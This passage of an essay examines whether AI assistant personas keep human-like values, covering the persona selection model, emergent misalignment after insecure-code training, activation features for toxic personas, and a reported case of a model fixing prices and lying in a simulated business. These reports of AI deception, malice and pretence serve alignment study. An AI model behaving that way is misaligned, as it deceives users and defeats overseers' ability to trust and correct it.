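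There are also positive reasons to think a human-like character could survive further training. Marks and colleagues argue that the base model already contains flexible machinery for portraying agents with goals, and that training tends to adapt existing machinery rather than replace it. They compare this with evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues' finding that language models resist further training and drift back towards tendencies from the prediction stage. This resistance could preserve a decent character during reinforcement learning, or equally a bad one during safety training.

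Byrnes thinks any such inheritance would eventually run out. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find new sciences. He argues that the models would have to decide which of their ideas to keep based on results. As they learned more from their own discoveries, the influence of human text would fade.

Developers could try to prevent this by mixing in training on good character throughout. That training works today partly because people who write "I will be honest" mostly go on to be honest, and a model that had moved far enough from human text might no longer connect saying it with doing it. Nobody has run an experiment like the sealed world. The proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 are a poor substitute, because solving problems that mathematicians had already posed is a much smaller step than founding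 a science. Byrnes has identified a way for values to change along with ability, but how much they change would depend on what the later training rewards and how long it lasts.

### If the ceiling fails because authors are pooled

A model that combines the writing of many authors can outperform them without being rewarded for results. In chess, denoising works because the players' mistakes scatter around a best move, which the rules determine. A moral question may also have a right answer, but sampling at a low temperature will produce it only if it is also the most common answer.

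Suppose 45% of authors write that a doctor must never lie to a dying patient, 30% that the doctor may lie if the family asks, and 25% that the doctor may lie whenever it would spare the patient distress. At a temperature of 0.5, the model gives the first answer 57% of the time, and near zero it always does. If the first and last percentages were swapped, it would give the last answer just as consistently. Pooling the authors' answers in this way makes the character more predictable, but it would take a separate argument to show that it also makes the character wiser.

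Moral errors that most authors share survive a lower sampling temperature, just as a chess mistake does when most players make it. Imagine a model trained on the writing of a society where 90% of authors defend slavery and 10% condemn it. At a temperature of 1, one answer in ten condemns slavery. At 0.5, about one in eighty does, and near zero, none do. Lowering the temperature therefore removes the minority's view, even though that view was right.

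Denoising can still improve conduct when people agree on a standard and fall short of it at random. If everyone who answers questions on a forum believes in being patient, but each snaps at different provocations, a model that gives the most common kind of reply will be more patient than any of them, and so better by their own standards.

Skill selection is less reliable for values than for facts. It works for facts if people write most about what they understand, but people may write most about a moral question because they feel strongly about it. If 10% of people hold an extreme view and each writes ten times as many texts on the question as anyone else, they produce 100 of every 190 texts, or 53%, so the most common answer in the data is one that 90% of people reject.

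Pooling authors' opinions can even produce a set of opinions that nobody holds. For example, three authors might all agree that farming fish for convenience is wrong if fish feel pain and if causing pain for convenience is wrong.

| | Do fish feel pain? | Is causing pain for convenience wrong? | Is farming fish for convenience wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second author | Yes | No | No |
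| Third author | No | Yes | No |
| Most common answer | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author is consistent, but the most common answers to each question contradict one another, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. A language model would show this contradiction mainly when a user asks the questions in separate conversations. Within one conversation, after the model answers yes to the first two questions, the first author becomes the likely speaker, so the model would also answer yes to the third.

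Pooling gives little reason to expect alien values, since each answer comes from the human authors, and no general reason to expect values better than theirs.

### If the predictor does not think like a person

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that because human text is hard to predict, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do. If he's right, the model that simulates a kind character may be nothing like that character.

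*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of an actress who can predict how the drunks in a bar will behave without being drunk herself. Similarly, a model could predict what a compassionate person will write next without its calculation involving any compassion.

Comparing a predictor to an actress playing a part can mislead people into assuming that the predictor has plans of its own. An actress has plans, such as a career, because she was a person before she took the part. Unusual methods of prediction don't imply aims. A weather forecasting program calculates in ways no person does, and nobody thinks it has aims.

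A capable model could simulate a character that has goals without having any goals of its own. Marks and colleagues call a version of this idea the operating system view, in which the model is like a neutral simulation and the character is like a person inside it.

Yudkowsky's premise about non-human thinking is also open to dispute. Kulveit replied that limits on data and computation could push a model towards human ways of thinking or away from them, so the difficulty of the task doesn't settle which. Even if a model thinks in an entirely foreign way, that removes only one reason to trust it, the assumption that its kind words come from the same source as a person's. Showing that the model has aims that conflict with the character's would require evidence of those aims, such as outputs that can't be explained as the character's.

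### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, in which post-training mostly selects and refines one of the base model's characters, is also a proposal about how that character gets its values. It treats each training example as evidence about which character the Assistant is. When developers train the model to give reply $y$ to request $x$, the probability of each possible character $c$ changes roughly according to Bayes' rule:

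$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c).$$

To predict the effect of a training example, one should ask what sort of character would reply that way. The proposal allows for new abilities. For instance, no character in human text knows the special format Claude uses to operate other software, so the model has to learn during post-training that the Assistant knows it.

The most striking evidence is emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer simple programming requests with code containing security flaws. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world, although none of the training examples expressed such a desire.

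To illustrate the proposal's explanation, suppose the Assistant could be one of three characters who differ in how often they insert a security flaw into code without being asked.

| Character | Initial probability | How often it adds a flaw | Probability after one flawed example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and helpful | 98% | 0.1% | 23% | 0.1% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 5% | 18% | 3% |
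| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 59% | 97% |

Two examples are enough to make the malicious character by far the most likely. Real training moves a model in much smaller steps, but the direction would be the same. A malicious character is also more likely to talk about harming people, so the change would show up in conversations unrelated to code.

The same reasoning predicts a remedy, which developers call inoculation prompting. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, all three characters might write it nine times in ten, so the reply is no evidence about which character is speaking, and the probabilities stay at 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same insecure code don't become broadly misaligned when the requests ask for it. They compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to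 bully.

The two models learned to write essentially the same code, yet only one turned malicious. The context in which it used that skill, rather than the skill itself, changed its values.

In a later experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. Another model learned to talk like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it behaved like the murderous Terminator of that film.

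Plain statements can also shape a character. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

If statements about AI affect how AI characters behave, stories about murderous machines might also affect it. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI disasters. The prompt supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had one. But it does suggest that the paperclips came from such writing, since nothing in Claude's training would plausibly reward an interest in them. *Alignment Pretraining* tested the influence of such text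 directly. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the prediction data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have also looked for these characters in models' activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, each of which tends to be active for a particular concept. Wang and colleagues used one on versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after narrow training. They found a "toxic persona" feature that had become more active, and adjusting it strengthened or weakened the misaligned behaviour. In documents from the prediction stage, the same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests that the narrow training drew on a type of character the model had already learned.

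Chen and colleagues found similar signals for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Both training and prompting can shift these signals, as one would expect if training a character and describing one in a prompt have similar effects. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that corresponds to being an assistant. This direction also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Shifting a finished model's activations the opposite way appears to make it stop identifying as an AI assistant.

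This evidence may make the proposal look better supported than it is. Marks and colleagues point out that features inherited from the prediction stage may be easier to interpret, so researchers using current tools would miss whatever post-training creates from scratch. In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model, and these often related to refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions. Even so few features could have a large effect on behaviour.

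### Could the proposal have explained the opposite result?

The explanation of emergent misalignment came after the discovery, and a critic could say it would have fitted any outcome. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the same explanation could have worked just as well if the trained model had only become sloppy.

The result depends heavily on the numbers in the example. If half the possible characters were careless and only 0.5% malicious, the careless character would still lead by 89% to 9% after one flawed example. The two would be level after two examples, and the malicious character would lead by 91% to 9% after three, because it adds flaws more consistently. But if careless programmers added such flaws as often as malicious ones, no number of examples would make the malicious character more likely than the careless one.

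Defenders can answer that the vulnerabilities in the experiment's code looked deliberate, since there was no apparent reason for them. That's plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how strongly such code is associated with malice in human text. The bird names are harder to dismiss, because archaic names are much better evidence of a 19th-century writer than of a modern one. The best support for the defenders' view would be a surprising result that someone had predicted from the text before running the experiment.

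Some behaviour also looks unlike that of any character. Marks and colleagues mention nonsense strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests, and a model that says 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They attribute these to flaws in the portrayal, like a fictional scientist who gets the boiling point of water wrong because the novelist doesn't know it. This explanation is reasonable in each case, but if every failure counts as a poor portrayal, the proposal becomes hard to refute.

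### Whether anything besides the character has goals

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the character accounts for all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour. The opposite extreme from the operating system view compares the model to a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the model has its own goals and could stop playing the Assistant.

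There are also intermediate possibilities. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or to portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob's denial is sincere, so a search for a dishonest character would find nothing, even though the system as a whole deceives the user.

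One experiment tests whether the Assistant's preferences affect what the model writes outside the Assistant's own turns. In the user's message, the user promises to flip a coin and ask for the answer to an easy dice problem if it lands heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

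The researchers repeated this with 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks the model prefers with each of five it dislikes and swapping which side of the coin went with which task. The finished model consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%. So the preference came from post-training, and the finished model isn't simply predicting what a user would write.

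A shoggoth with the same preferences as the Assistant would explain this result. So would traits of the Assistant leaking into other speakers' lines, or a model that has learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence strongly favours any of these explanations. The experiment does rule out the simplest view, that a post-trained model remains a neutral predictor of everyone except the Assistant.

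### Whether heavy reinforcement learning distorts the character

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no human character to start from. Silver and colleagues showed this in 2017 with programs that began from random parameters and reached superhuman play at chess and Go. Marks and colleagues therefore expect more post-training to create more opportunities for goals that don't belong to any character. But they add that developers substantially scaled up post-training during 2025, and the persona selection model didn't seem to become a worse guide to behaviour. This is their impression, not a measurement, and their company trains its models to have a particular character.

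The training might also keep the character but gradually change it. A character trained to be honest and helpful could come to believe that a convenient falsehood isn't dishonest, or put helpfulness ahead of honesty whenever the two conflict. It could also start to value things that were once only useful for its tasks, such as acquiring information or impressing the people who judge its work. Each change might be small, and the final character might still describe itself as honest.

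Observers often can't tell from behaviour alone whether they are seeing such a distorted character or a separate set of goals behind it. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximize profit in a simulated business, agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The model could have been portraying a ruthless businessman, a familiar character in human text. Reinforcement learning that rewarded results could also have produced the same conduct without such a character to copy.

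Researchers could learn more by saving copies of a model at many points during reinforcement learning and checking whether the features that control the character's behaviour in early copies still control it in later ones. If the features kept their influence while the conduct got worse, that would suggest the character had changed. If they lost their influence while the model still pursued goals effectively, the character would no longer be a good explanation of the model's behaviour.

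### What ability can reveal about values

Having a value requires some ability. A character can't reliably respect people's consent if the predictor has no usable concept of consent. But understanding a value isn't enough to make a character act on it, because the predictor needs the same concept to portray someone who deliberately violates consent.

Human-level ability does not imply human values. The training text includes writing by cruel people and stories about villains, and a character can resemble any of them. A character with superhuman ability need not have inhuman values either. ChessFormer 1000 outplayed the people it learned from by choosing moves they commonly chose. Similarly, a model trained on polite letters might write more politely than any of the people who wrote them, without having a motive they lacked.

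How a system acquired its ability is better evidence about its values than how able it is. If an assistant learned to behave kindly mainly by imitating kind people, its kindness is some evidence of how it will behave in new situations, because human kindness usually isn't a cover for something else. The same conduct is weaker evidence if the assistant learned it from rewards that a convincing pretence would also have earned. In that case, greater ability adds to the risk, because a more able system can keep up a pretence for longer and do more harm when it stops.
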